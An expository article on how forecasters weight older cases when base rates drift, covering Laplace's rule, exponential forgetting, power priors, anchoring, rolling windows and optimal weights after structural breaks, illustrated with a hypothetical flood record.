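# Discounting older cases when base rates drift over time

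## Base rates that drift

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among past cases of some kind. Suppose a commuter's bus came late on 9 of the last 30 weekday mornings. The base rate of lateness is 30%, and if the commuter knows nothing else about tomorrow, 30% is a sensible estimate of the chance that the bus will be late. Those 30 mornings are the reference class, meaning the past cases that the forecaster judges similar enough to the new case to learn from.

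The choice of reference class affects the estimate. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek points out that an event's probability can change with how it is classified, and argues that every major interpretation of probability has some version of this problem. In November 2021, *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter of lecture notes on forecasting, asked how likely Joe Biden was to be US president three years later. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, which gives 84%. Excluding the five terms that ended before the point Biden had reached in his gives 49 of 53, or 92%. A mortality table for a 78-year-old man gives about 85%. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* concludes that a reference class always depends on a model of the world.

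Cases also differ in age, and if the frequency of an outcome changes over time, old cases describe conditions that no longer hold. One example in the same lecture notes is whether a forecast of military conflict between France and the United States should take account of the Quasi-War, which the two countries fought at sea in the 1790s. Discarding old cases leaves fewer cases, though, and a frequency based on only a handful is unreliable. Discounting is a compromise that keeps old cases in the count but gives them less weight than recent ones. Insurers, economists and people forecasting artificial intelligence all have to decide how much less. The AI forecasters can start their data anywhere from a few years ago to the beginnings of human history.

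### Laplace's rule of succession

The classical formula for turning a count into a probability gives every case the same weight. It is the rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

probability that the next case is a success = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Laplace starts by assuming that the unknown rate p is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Each observed case makes some values of p more probable and others less. Averaging p over the updated probabilities gives the formula above. The result is the same as if one imaginary success and one imaginary failure had been added to the record, so the rule never returns 0% or 100%.

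The best-known application is Laplace's own. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), he took 5,000 years of recorded history, with 1,826,213 daily sunrises, and put the odds of another at 1,826,214 to 1. The rule measures only the support that comes from repetition, and Laplace adds in the next sentence that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs days and seasons. Critics have ridiculed the calculation ever since, usually without mentioning that sentence.

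Laplace's derivation of the rule of succession also assumes that one constant rate lay behind all the cases. In *The Rule of Succession*, the statistician Sandy Zabell (1989) traces how later writers restated this assumption as exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable for a forecaster who would assign the same probability to its outcomes in any order. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves exactly like one with a constant but unknown rate. According to Zabell, it follows that anyone who judges past and future cases exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect future frequencies to resemble past ones. This requirement doesn't apply to forecasters who don't judge the cases exchangeable.

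Laplace's essay also considers the opposite extreme, in which someone swaps the coin before every throw and "the past can shed no light upon the future". Most real records fall somewhere between this case and that of a coin that never changes, where every old throw is as informative as the latest.

### One record, six explanations

Suppose floods closed a particular road in 6 of the first 40 years on record and in 8 of the last 20. The rate is 14/60, or 23%, over all 60 years, but 40% over the last 20. Laplace's rule gives nearly the same figures, 15/62 (24%) and 9/22 (41%), so changing the formula does not resolve the difference. The rule uses only totals, so it would still give 24% for the full record if the order of the years were reversed and floods had become rarer, even though few people would make the same forecast in both cases.

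How much weight the older years deserve depends on why floods were more frequent in the last 20 years. The difference may be luck. If the flood rate never changed, the older years are as informative as the recent ones, and 23% is the right estimate. Every way of placing 14 floods among 60 years would then be equally likely, and 3.5% of those arrangements put eight or more in the last 20 years. Including splits in the other direction that are at least as unlikely raises the figure to about 5%. That is fairly strong evidence of a change if someone fixed the 20-year cut in advance, but weaker if an analyst chose it after seeing where the contrast was greatest.

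The other possibilities are drift, meaning a change over time in the underlying rate rather than chance variation in the outcomes, or a change in the record itself. Machine-learning researchers classify drift because fraud detectors and demand forecasts become less accurate as the world changes from what it was in their training data. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish sudden, gradual, incremental and recurrent change. In "gradual" change, old and new patterns occur side by side for a period, while "incremental" change passes slowly through intermediate stages. For a single rate the two look much alike, since a mixture of old and new patterns also produces an intermediate frequency. It matters more whether the rate is moving in a consistent direction.

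From here on, "gradual drift" means that the base rate changes in small steps. Along a river, for example, builders pave some land upstream, farmers give up some fields, and trees grow back. This year's river is then much like last year's, but much less like the river of 50 years ago. Old years are still useful, but less so the older they are, which is the situation that discounted counts fit best.

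A break is a sudden, lasting change at one date. Khan and Sadaoui give the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on consumer behaviour as an example; on the river, it might be the removal of a dam. If the dam was removed at the end of year 40, the estimate from the years after that is 40%. Fading the weights by age would be a mistake, because year 41 is as informative as year 60, while year 40 reflects conditions that no longer hold. It is better to use a cut-off and exclude all the years before the break, provided somebody knows the date.

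A steady trend has a different consequence, which is easy to miss. Suppose the rate has risen by the same amount every year. A straight line through the two averages, 15% at the middle of the first 40 years and 40% at the middle of the last 20, climbs by about 0.8 percentage points a year and reaches 49% in year 61. Even the recent average is now too low, because it describes the river as it was about ten years ago. Dropping the old years would not cure this. They are what fixes the slope, so they belong in the calculation, as points on a line and not as votes for a low rate. (The same line starts slightly below zero in year 1, so it can only be an approximation.)

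If the base rate moves in a cycle, the oldest cases may be the most relevant. Suppose 40 dry years alternate with 20 wet ones and the wet spell has just ended. Year 61 then resembles year 1, and the estimate is 15%. Weighting cases by recency alone would instead give the most weight to the wet years. Khan and Sadaoui's examples of recurrent change are seasonal, like holiday spending, so a few years of data are enough to show the repetition. Sixty years of river data would cover only one cycle, so evidence that the cycle repeats would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from longer rainfall records.

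Finally, the river may have stayed the same while the record-keeping changed. Perhaps the highway department began to log every closure in year 41, and before that only the worst floods reached the newspapers. If the true rate was 40% throughout and three in every eight early floods were recorded, the observed rate for the first 40 years would be 15%. Such under-recording is common in real datasets. The remedy is to correct the early count, or to leave it out if nobody can estimate how much the early observers missed. Estimating the speed of drift would not help, because the true rate would have been constant.

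The same 14 floods are thus compatible with forecasts of 15% to 49% for next year. Knowledge of the dam, the rainfall or the log-book might settle which forecast is right, but counting more carefully will not. Similarly, astronomy is a better guide to whether the sun will rise than a tally of past sunrises.

### Sampling error and drift error

Forecasters often have to decide how much of the past to use without knowing whether the rate has changed. If they use few cases, the estimate is prone to sampling error. With 20 years of data, for example, one more or one fewer flood changes the estimate by five percentage points. Drift error comes from using cases generated by a rate different from today's. Adding older years reduces sampling error but, if the rate has changed, usually increases drift error.

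Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true current rate:

mean squared error = variance + (bias)²

Variance measures sampling error, which is how much the estimate scatters by chance. Bias is the gap between the estimate's average value and today's rate, so here it measures drift error. The table applies the formula to two possible histories of the river, one with a constant rate of 23.3% and one with a rate that jumps from 15% to 40% after year 40. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

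| True history | Years used | Variance | Squared bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | All 60 | 0.0030 | 0 | 5.5 points |
| Constant rate | Last 20 | 0.0089 | 0 | 9.5 points |
| Break after year 40 | All 60 | 0.0028 | 0.0278 | 17.5 points |
| Break after year 40 | Last 20 | 0.0120 | 0 | 11.0 points |

With a constant rate, discarding the first 40 years makes the typical error more than two-thirds larger. With the break, keeping them is the worse mistake. But a change in the rate does not by itself make old cases harmful, because slightly outdated cases can still help when recent ones are scarce. If today's rate is 40%, for example, using all 60 years still beats using only the last 20 as long as the earlier rate was between about 26% and 40%.

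Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, give a general version of this result. They estimate a current average from the k most recent periods and split the possible error into a part due to change and a part due to limited data. Suppose there is one case per year and the rate can move by at most Δ a year. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the error is then at most

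(k − 1)Δ + 1/√k

The first term grows with every year added, while the second shrinks, quickly at first and then slowly. The best k is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), so if the rate moves eight times more slowly, it is best to look back four times as far. This bound is for the worst case, in which the rate moves in the same direction every year. A rate that moves back and forth causes less error.

Simulations show the same pattern. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) tracks how inflation's response to the state of the economy changes over time, using artificial data where the true path is known. Estimates from the latest 40 periods were erratic, while those from the latest 160 were smooth but followed the truth with a long delay. A window of 80 periods was the least inaccurate. An average over the past W periods is in effect centred about W/2 periods ago, which is also why the 20-year flood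 rate lagged ten years behind a steady trend.

Weighting all cases equally is therefore a substantive choice. Prati and de Faria (2026) write in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that equal weighting "assumes an unchanging world", and they replace it with weights that depend on recency. Such weights often use a discount factor, λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a case's weight for each period it ages.

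Economists use the same arithmetic to value future outcomes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, £100 due in ten years is worth about £74 today, because people prefer to have money sooner or could invest it in the meantime. Discounting old cases instead reduces how much they count as evidence about the present rate. Giving less weight to a flood 50 years ago doesn't imply that it did less damage. A planner should discount old floods if the river has been changing and count them in full if it has not, regardless of how much the planner values the future relative to the present.

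## Exponential forgetting

Exponential forgetting multiplies a case's weight by the same factor λ in every period, with no cutoff date. With λ = 0.95 and yearly periods, last year's case counts 95% as much as this year's, a case from ten years ago 60%, and one from fifty years ago 8%. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, credit the best-known version to R. G. Brown, who applied it to demand forecasting in 1956. They also mention an early use in sport, a 1997 model of football results by Dixon and Coles.

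### Updating the counts

For yes/no outcomes the forecaster stores two numbers, the discounted successes S and the discounted failures F. When a new case arrives, the update is

S ← λS + y

F ← λF + (1 − y)

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the record begins with a flood, followed by two dry years. After the first year S is 1 and F is 0. After the second, S is 0.95 and F is 1. After the third, S is 0.9025 and F is 1.95, so the estimated rate S/(S + F) is 31.6%, a little below the 33.3% that equal weights give.

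A forecaster can include a prior by adding *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures to the counts, which makes the estimate (*S* + *a*)/(*S* + *F* + *a* + *b*). Laplace's rule is the case with *a* = *b* = 1 and no discounting. The beta distribution with parameters *S* + *a* and *F* + *b* describes the forecaster's uncertainty about the rate, so statisticians call the method a discounted beta-binomial model. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017) uses this update in a program that repeatedly chooses among several options whose success rates change.

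On the flood record, with λ = 0.95, the last 20 years have a total weight of 12.8 and the first 40 years a total weight of 6.2. If floods were spread evenly within each stretch, the estimate without a prior is

(0.40 × 12.8 + 0.15 × 6.2) / 19.1 = 32%

Unlike in Laplace's rule, the order of events now matters. The estimate would be 40% if all eight recent floods had come in the last eight years, and 24% if they had come in the first eight of the last 20 years. One more year of data raises the 32% estimate to 35% if there is a flood and lowers it to 30% if there isn't.

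The same method works for event counts. Floods might close the road several times in one year, and the quantity of interest is then a rate per year, which can exceed 1. The usual model is a Poisson distribution for the yearly count, with a gamma distribution for the uncertainty about its rate. The forecaster stores discounted events E and discounted years N:

E ← λE + number of events this year

N ← λN + 1

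The estimated rate is E/N, or (E + a)/(N + b) with a prior equivalent to a events in b years. Suppose every past flood year had exactly one closure, so that E is 6.07 and N is 19.08, and the next year has three closures. Discounting the old totals by another year reduces them to 5.77 and 18.12, so the new rate is (5.77 + 3)/(18.12 + 1), or 0.46 closures a year, which corresponds to a 37% chance of at least one closure in a year.

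*Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (Triantafyllopoulos, 2008) applies a close relative of this rule to annual immigration to the United States from 1820 to 1960. It uses a discount factor of 0.5, chosen so that the forecasts would follow the peaks. At this value, the stored record never amounts to more than two years' worth of data, and each forecast mostly repeats the last year or two. A plot shows the forecasts close to the data, but this is weak support for 0.5, because copying last year's figure will produce good-looking forecasts for any series that changes slowly.

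### Weighting the likelihood

Multiplying the counts by λ is equivalent to weighting each case's log-likelihood by its age. The log-likelihood of a candidate rate p, given one case, is the logarithm of the probability that p assigned to what happened: log p for a flood and log(1 − p) for a dry year. Multiplying each case's term by λ raised to the power of its age and adding them up gives

S log p + F log(1 − p)

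with the same S and F as in the update above. This expression is highest at p = S/(S + F). For event counts, the weighted sum is E log r − N r, where r is the rate, and it is highest at E/N. Multiplying a log-likelihood by a weight is the same as raising the likelihood to that power, so a case with weight one half enters as the square root of its likelihood.

The likelihood version applies to any model with a likelihood, including regressions where there are no successes and failures to count. McCarthy and Jensen (2014), in *Power Weighted Densities for Time Series Data*, use it to estimate how the returns of 30 stock portfolios respond to market factors, from monthly data that begin in 1926. They discount each observation's contribution to the likelihood but leave the model for that observation unchanged.

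### Half-life, total weight and effective sample size

A discount factor λ is easier to interpret as a half-life, the age at which a case counts half as much as a new one. The half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(λ), or 13.5 years for λ = 0.95. The table gives the half-life for four discount factors, with two measures of how much data the estimate is based on once the record is long. The last column shows the result of applying each factor to the 60-year flood record without a prior.

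| λ | Half-life | Total weight, 1/(1 − λ) | Effective sample size, (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) | Flood estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 years | 10 | 19 | 37% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 years | 20 | 39 | 32% |
| 0.98 | 34.3 years | 50 | 99 | 27% |
| 0.99 | 69.0 years | 100 | 199 | 25% |

The total weight is the sum 1 + λ + λ² + …, which approaches 1/(1 − λ) as the record grows. With λ = 0.95, this limit is 20, so each new outcome eventually makes up 1/20 of the total. The estimate then moves 5% of the way toward 1 after a flood and 5% of the way toward 0 after a dry year. The total weight also determines how much the record counts relative to a prior. A prior worth 20 imaginary cases will always count at least as much as the whole discounted record.

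The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases whose average would have the same sampling variance as the weighted average. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It exceeds the total weight because a case with weight one half adds half as much as a new case to the total but only a quarter as much to the variance. Two cases with weights 1 and 0.5, for example, have a total weight of 1.5 and an effective sample size of 1.8. Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, prove that the variance of an exponentially weighted average never falls below (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) times the variance of one observation, however long the record is and wherever it has gaps. More history therefore cannot make the estimate arbitrarily precise, even if the rate has never changed.

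The 60 flood years have a total weight of 19.1 and an effective sample size of 35.6. If the rate had been constant at 23.3%, the typical sampling error would be 7.1 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for all 60 years counted equally and 9.5 for the last 20 alone. Using the total weight instead of the effective sample size would give 9.7 points, overstating the sampling error by more than a third.

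The total weight is usually a better guide than the effective sample size to uncertainty about today's rate, because sampling variance leaves out the error from drift. In a standard discounted model for normally distributed data, which McCarthy and Jensen set out for comparison, the variance of the current level is the variance of one observation divided by the total weight. When λ is 0.95, that is almost twice the sampling variance, and the difference is due to drift, provided λ suits the speed at which the level really moves. The beta distribution makes a similar allowance, since its width depends on S + F. The effective sample size is useful for calculating how much the estimate would scatter if the rate had stayed constant.

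### Widening yesterday's posterior

Bayesian statisticians derive the same update differently. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the posterior, which is the distribution over the rate after the latest data, becomes the prior for the next update. Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022) point out in *BAM* that under this procedure the expected variance of the posterior only falls as data accumulate. If the rate changes, the forecaster grows more confident in a value that may be obsolete, and each new case has less influence than the last.

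A remedy that Triantafyllopoulos traces to a 1979 paper by Smith is to flatten the distribution between periods:

prior for next year ∝ (posterior for this year)^λ

where ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose the posterior makes a flood rate of 30% four times as probable as a rate of 50%. After one year of flattening with λ = 0.95, it is 3.7 times as probable. Every such ratio moves closer to 1, but no ratio crosses 1, so the most probable value, or mode, stays where it was while the distribution around it widens.

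With a flat prior, the posterior for a yes/no rate is proportional to p^S (1 − p)^F. Raising it to the power λ multiplies both exponents by λ, which is the discounting step in the update. If the highway department stopped keeping records for ten years, the mode for the flooded road would stay at 32%, but the standard deviation of the beta distribution would grow from 10.0 to 12.5 percentage points. Raj and Kalyani rely on this added uncertainty to make their program more likely to retry options it has not tried recently.

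The same flattening step appears in work on training neural networks. In *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening*, Parshakova, Gower and Orenstein (2026) treat each noisy gradient (the estimated direction in which to adjust the network) as an observation from a slowly changing distribution. They raise the posterior to a power below 1 between observations, and the resulting method closely resembles Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

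Medical statisticians use a related tool, the power prior, to borrow data from earlier studies. In *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, Ibrahim and Chen (2000) build a prior for a new study by raising the likelihood of the historical data to a power a₀, which lies between 0 (ignore the old study) and 1 (pool it fully with the new one). As *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains, this amounts to adding a₀ × n₀ patients from an old study of n₀, so 200 past patients with a₀ = 0.3 count as 60. A power prior gives everyone in the old study the same weight, whereas exponential forgetting gives each past period its own power, λ for last year, λ² for the year before, and so on.

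The Bayesian reading relies on Smith's principle, which in Triantafyllopoulos's account is that the passage of time should leave the best decision unchanged and increase its expected loss. This is reasonable for a forecaster who thinks the rate may have moved but has no idea in which direction. The principle holds for a step loss, under which all guesses within a fixed distance of the truth are equally good and all others are equally bad. A forecaster who minimises squared error would report the mean instead of the mode, and the mean moves slightly toward 50% as the distribution widens.

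McCarthy and Jensen offer a second argument, which does not depend on a loss function. Someone unsure how far back to look could form one posterior from the latest case alone, another from the latest two, and so on up to the full record. The power-weighted posterior is the distribution with the smallest weighted average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, from these candidates. For λ = 0.95, the weights are 5% on the latest case alone, 4.75% on the latest two, and so on downward. The argument shows that the formula is a sensible compromise given those weights, but it does not justify the weights themselves.

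Neither argument determines λ or shows that it should be the same every year. Medicine has the same problem, where the main criticism of power priors is the difficulty of choosing a₀, according to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*. Neither argument relies on a description of how the rate moves, although exponential weights are optimal in the long run for normally distributed data whose level follows a random walk. The practical case for discounting is therefore largely empirical. For example, using 5,000 daily sales records from the M5 forecasting competition, Bai and Chu found that discounting reduced their measure of forecast error by about 9% on validation data.

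The result of flattening also depends on the scale. The calculation above flattens the distribution of the rate p. If the forecaster expresses the same beliefs as a distribution over the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), flattening it keeps the mean of p fixed instead of the mode, and multiplies both parameters of the beta distribution by λ, including the part that came from the prior. For the flood record, flattening the distribution of p gives an estimate of 34% and flattening that of the log-odds gives 32%, but the two estimates are far apart after a long run without events.

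### What the estimate returns to

As old cases lose weight, the estimate depends more on new cases. The prior also affects the estimate, and the result depends on whether the forecaster discounts the prior.

One option is to discount the prior along with the data. This is standard in engineering, where recursive least squares updates a regression's coefficients as each measurement arrives. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) gives as background a version in which the penalty for departing from the starting value shrinks by the factor λ at every step, just like the errors on old measurements. The starting value soon stops mattering, and if new measurements carry no information about some coefficient, uncertainty about it can grow without limit, which engineers call covariance windup. In the flood record, this would happen only if the years went unobserved, because a dry year is also an observation.

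The alternative is to discount the data and keep the prior at full strength. The prior then acts as an anchor, the value toward which the estimate returns. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* does this for a single old study by adding the study's discounted successes and failures to an undiscounted initial prior. Bai and Chu calculate how much influence an anchor retains when discounting continues indefinitely. With λ = 0.95, a prior worth φ imaginary cases has a share of at least φ/(φ + 20) in the estimate. For Laplace's two imaginary cases, this is at least 9%, however many years pass. Without discounting, the share would shrink toward zero.

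Smith flattens the distribution of p by raising it to a power. With a flat prior, this has the same effect as discounting only the data, because a flat distribution raised to any power is still flat. With any other prior, it discounts the prior as well, so the estimate drifts back toward 50%, the mean of a flat distribution. Few forecasters would choose 50% as the long-run chance of a flood. McCarthy and Jensen note that their own method differs from Smith's because it discounts only the likelihood.

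Donker van Heel and Shephard make the anchor explicit and give it a parameter of its own. Their method has a discount parameter λ and an anchoring parameter α, both between 0 and 1. For each past period they take a mixture of two log-likelihoods. A share α goes to the log-likelihood of what happened, and the remaining 1 − α to the expected log-likelihood, averaged over the outcomes that the long-run process would produce. They then discount the mixture by age and find the rate that maximises the sum. The calculation covers a large class of models, and for both yes/no outcomes and Poisson counts the answer is simple if the long-run average is constant:

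estimate = α × (exponentially weighted rate) + (1 − α) × (long-run average)

Once the record is long, the yearly update is

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × [α × latest outcome + (1 − α) × long-run average]

Setting α = 1 removes the anchor, so a high anchoring parameter means weak anchoring.

The next table applies these choices to the flooded road, with λ = 0.95 wherever there is discounting. It starts from the 60-year record, after which no floods occur. For Donker van Heel and Shephard's method, the long-run average is fixed at the 60-year rate of 23.3%.

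| Method | Now | After 20 years without a flood | After 60 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, no discounting | 24% | 18% | 12% | 0%, slowly |
| Data and Laplace's prior both discounted | 32% | 11% | 1.4% | 0%, quickly |
| Data discounted, Laplace's prior kept whole | 34% | 15% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Weak anchoring, α = 0.95 | 31% | 12% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Stronger anchoring, α = 0.70 | 29% | 15% | 8.0% | 7.0% |

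If the forecaster discounts everything, the estimate falls by a constant percentage each year and ends up lower than the evidence supports. After 120 years without a flood, the estimate is about 0.06% a year, or one flood in 1,500 years. But a road with a true rate of 1% a year would go 120 years without a flood about 30% of the time. An effective sample size of 39 is too small to distinguish between these rates.

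An anchor prevents this by setting a floor, but the floor is an assumption. With Laplace's prior it is 1/22, from one imaginary flood among 22 real and imaginary years, so the estimate would still be 4.5% after five centuries without a flood. In Donker van Heel and Shephard's method the floor is (1 − α) times the long-run average, which is 7.0% with α = 0.70. The floor for their forecast of the coming year is 7.3%, because that year has no outcome yet and the anchor gets slightly more weight. Laplace's rule without discounting has no floor, and its estimate can keep falling for as long as there are no floods.

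The anchor mattered little when Donker van Heel and Shephard applied their method to a monthly US survey from 1978 to 2025, in which households say whether their finances are improving or getting worse. The best fit had α = 0.95 and λ = 0.65, which gives a half-life of only 1.6 months. They conclude that shifts in household expectations tend to last a long time.

The anchor in this application is the plain average over all 573 months. That is a natural choice if the rate fluctuates around a stable level, but it gives every past case, however old, full weight in part of the estimate. If someone removed a dam upstream 20 years ago, a 60-year average is a poor anchor.

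Bai and Chu forecast demand for thousands of products that sell only occasionally. Their anchor is a prior shared by all the products in a group. They estimate it from the group's recent records, discounted at the same rate as each product's own history, so it can move over time. With only six months of history per product, removing the anchor raised forecast error by 5% in one collection of products and 12% in another, compared with about 1% when the full history was available. In a third collection, forecasts based on the full history were about 2% more accurate without the anchor. For the flooded road, the equivalent would be the recent flood rate on other roads along the same river, which is a good anchor only to the extent that those roads flood for the same reasons.

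### Trends, breaks and conditions that return

An exponentially weighted average lags behind a trend by the average age of its cases. In a long record this is λ/(1 − λ), or 19 years for λ = 0.95. In the 60-year flood record, the same λ gives a lag of 16 years. If the flood rate had been climbing steadily by 0.8 percentage points a year, the estimate from that record would be about 13 points below today's rate. Bai and Chu show more generally that if the rate changes by at most Δ a year, the lag in a long record biases the estimate by at most Δλ/(1 − λ). A smaller λ shortens the lag but increases sampling error, and no λ above 0 removes the lag as long as the trend continues. Anchoring the estimate to the long-run average makes the bias worse, because that average gives older cases even more weight.

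Exponential forgetting recovers slowly from a large break. In a long record, cases from before the break keep a share of the total weight equal to λ raised to the number of years since the break. With λ = 0.95, that share is one half after 13.5 years and one tenth after 45. The weights depend only on age, so they fall no faster when ten floods in a row have made it obvious that something changed. A forecaster who knows the date of the break can reset S and F by hand. When the date is unknown, discounting is a poor substitute for detecting it, because a λ low enough to recover quickly also throws away useful data in years when the base rate is stable.

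*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) states that most existing methods assume either abrupt changes or gradual drift, and proposes one that allows for both. The method tracks the time since the last reset to handle abrupt changes, and lets the model's parameters drift slowly between resets.

Exponential forgetting also gives little weight to old cases that become relevant again. In the earlier example of alternating dry and wet spells, the first year on record is among those most like the next one, but its weight is only 5%. Nassar and colleagues object to forgetting methods in general because such methods treat a return to earlier conditions as something new. They instead store all the old data and, whenever a new batch arrives, choose the combination of earlier batches that best predicts it, with an optional penalty for moving far from the initial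 prior.

They tested this on a simulated success rate that rose and fell between 20% and 80% in a cycle of 100 periods. Ordinary Bayesian updating settled on the cycle's average with very high confidence. The selective method followed the rate, and its uncertainty rose less when earlier conditions returned. However, each batch contained 15 trials, which gave the method enough data to compare with the past. One year on the flooded road gives a single yes or no, which is far too little to show which earlier decades that year resembles.

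## Rolling windows and breaks

A rolling window counts the most recent R periods equally and ignores everything older. Economists use the method widely and usually set the window's length by custom. *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) cites well-known forecasts of exchange rates and of inflation that both use ten years of data. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) reports that banking rules set only minimum requirements, such as 250 daily observations, and that researchers who choose portfolios tend to use five or ten years.

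### Windows and exponential weights compared

A window of R periods has an effective sample size of R, and its cases have an average age of (R − 1)/2. Exponential forgetting on a long record has the same effective sample size and average age when R = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.95, that is a window of 39 periods with an average age of 19. The two estimates then lag a steady trend by the same amount and have the same sampling error if the rate is constant, but they weight cases differently. Exponential forgetting gives 5% of the total weight to the newest case and 13.5% to cases too old to be in the window, while the window gives each of its 39 cases 2.6%.

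Ten years after a break, cases from before it still make up 74% of the window but only 60% of the exponential weights. The exponential estimate is better for about 31 years because it gives these old cases less weight. After that the window is better, and from year 39 it contains none of them.

*SynForecast* (2026) tests how forecasting methods that use different amounts of history respond to a break. It uses 300 artificial monthly series, each in two versions that are identical until one of them jumps to a new level. A neural network that used only the last 18 observations was almost unaffected by jumps before that window and strongly affected by jumps within it. An automated form of exponential smoothing, fitted to the whole history, lost a little accuracy when the jump was six or more months back. For a jump six months back, it lost far less accuracy than the network did.

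A window also has a defect of its own, because its estimate can change when an old case drops out. In year 60, a 39-year window on the flooded road covers years 22 to 60. Suppose three of the six early floods fell in that span, one of them in year 22. The window then holds 11 floods, for an estimate of 28.2%. If year 61 is dry, the estimate drops to 25.6%, entirely because the flood of year 22 has left the window. If year 61 brings a flood, the estimate doesn't change, since one flood replaces another. Exponential forgetting avoids these jumps because it reduces the weight of old cases gradually. The flood of year 22 carries 0.75% of the weight in year 60 and 0.71% a year later.

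### The best weights after one known break

A forecaster can also use weights that are neither equal nor smoothly fading. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, point out that for any set of weights, drift error depends only on the weights and on how the data changed. A more elaborate forecasting model cannot reduce this error, and a small effective sample size also supports only a simple model.

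*Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives an exact formula for the best weights when the change is a single break at a known date. Suppose each outcome equals an underlying level plus random noise, and the level shifts once. Let d be the size of the shift, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and let m and n be the number of cases before and after the break.

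All the old cases are equally misleading about today's level, so there is no reason to favour one over another, and equal weights within the group keep its variance as low as possible. The same goes for the new cases. All that remains is to decide what share W of the total weight the old group should get. Measured in units of the noise variance, the mean squared error is

W²(d² + 1/m) + (1 − W)²/n

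The first bracket is the squared error of the old average as a guide to today's level. It consists of d² from the shift and 1/m from sampling. The new average has only sampling error, 1/n. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W = (1/n) / (1/n + d² + 1/m)

This is the usual rule for combining two independent measurements, which weights each in inverse proportion to its squared error. W is never zero, because a biased measurement still carries some information.

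With 100 cases, a break after case 95 and d = 0.5, the old average has a squared error of 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, and the new average, from five cases, has 0.20. The old cases therefore keep 43% of the total weight, though each new case has about 25 times the weight of an old one. Together, the old cases are worth 3.8 new ones. However many old cases there are, they can never be worth more than 1/d² new cases, which is four for this break, one for d = 1 and a quarter for d = 2. Their share therefore shrinks as new cases arrive, and with 20 new cases it would be about 16%.

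In the earlier example of a dam removed after year 40, the flood rate jumped from 15% to 40%. The noise in a yes/no outcome has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), or 0.49 at the new rate, so d is again about 0.5. The noise is slightly smaller at the old rate, and allowing for this gives the first 40 years 15% of the weight and an estimate of 36%. The typical error is 10.1 percentage points, compared with 11.0 when only the last 20 years are used. Cutting off the data at the break is therefore slightly worse than the best choice here.

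Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, had already proposed keeping every observation and letting the weights differ across the intervals between breaks. Pesaran and colleagues add a comparison with simpler methods, part of which appears below. The figures are mean squared forecast errors relative to equal weights on all 100 cases, so lower is better. The "best window" is the single cut-off with the lowest error, and it may include cases from before the break.

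| Method | d = 0.5, 5 new cases | d = 2, 5 new cases | d = 0.5, 10 new cases | d = 2, 10 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights | 0.901 | 0.258 | 0.884 | 0.258 |
| New cases only | 0.971 | 0.260 | 0.907 | 0.259 |
| Best window | 0.939 | 0.259 | 0.899 | 0.259 |
| Exponential weights, λ = 0.95 | 0.951 | 0.739 | 0.919 | 0.576 |

The last row is calculated directly from the exponential weights. The paper's own entries (0.973, 0.872, 0.958 and 0.799) are too high for a discount factor of 0.95.

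After a large break, any method that drops the old cases does almost as well as the optimal weights. Exponential forgetting does much worse, because five periods after the break it still gives 77% of its weight to the old cases. After a small break with only five new cases, exponential forgetting beats using the new cases alone, since five cases are too few to rely on. The best window then includes the five new cases and about three old ones.

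These ratios include the noise in the next outcome, which no weighting can remove, so they understate the differences for anyone estimating a base rate. Without that noise, the squared error for the small break and five new cases is 0.113 with optimal weights, 0.200 with new cases only and 0.236 with equal weights.

### Is the break worth modelling?

The last two of those figures are close. A slightly smaller break would make it better to ignore the break altogether than to discard the old cases. The two options are equally accurate when

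d² × mn/(m + n) = 1

which for 95 old and five new cases means d = 0.46. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, build a statistical test on this threshold. A standard test asks whether the data are compatible with no break at all. Theirs asks whether the data are compatible with a break just large enough that splitting the record makes no difference to accuracy. If the date is known in advance, the squared gap between the old and new averages, divided by its sampling variance, has to exceed 7.00 instead of the usual 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level.

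On the flood record that statistic is 4.1. A standard test would therefore narrowly reject a constant rate, but Boot and Pick's test would not conclude that dropping the first 40 years improves the forecast. This doesn't show that keeping those years at full weight is better, because their test requires sufficient evidence in favor of splitting, and the flood data are too few to provide it.

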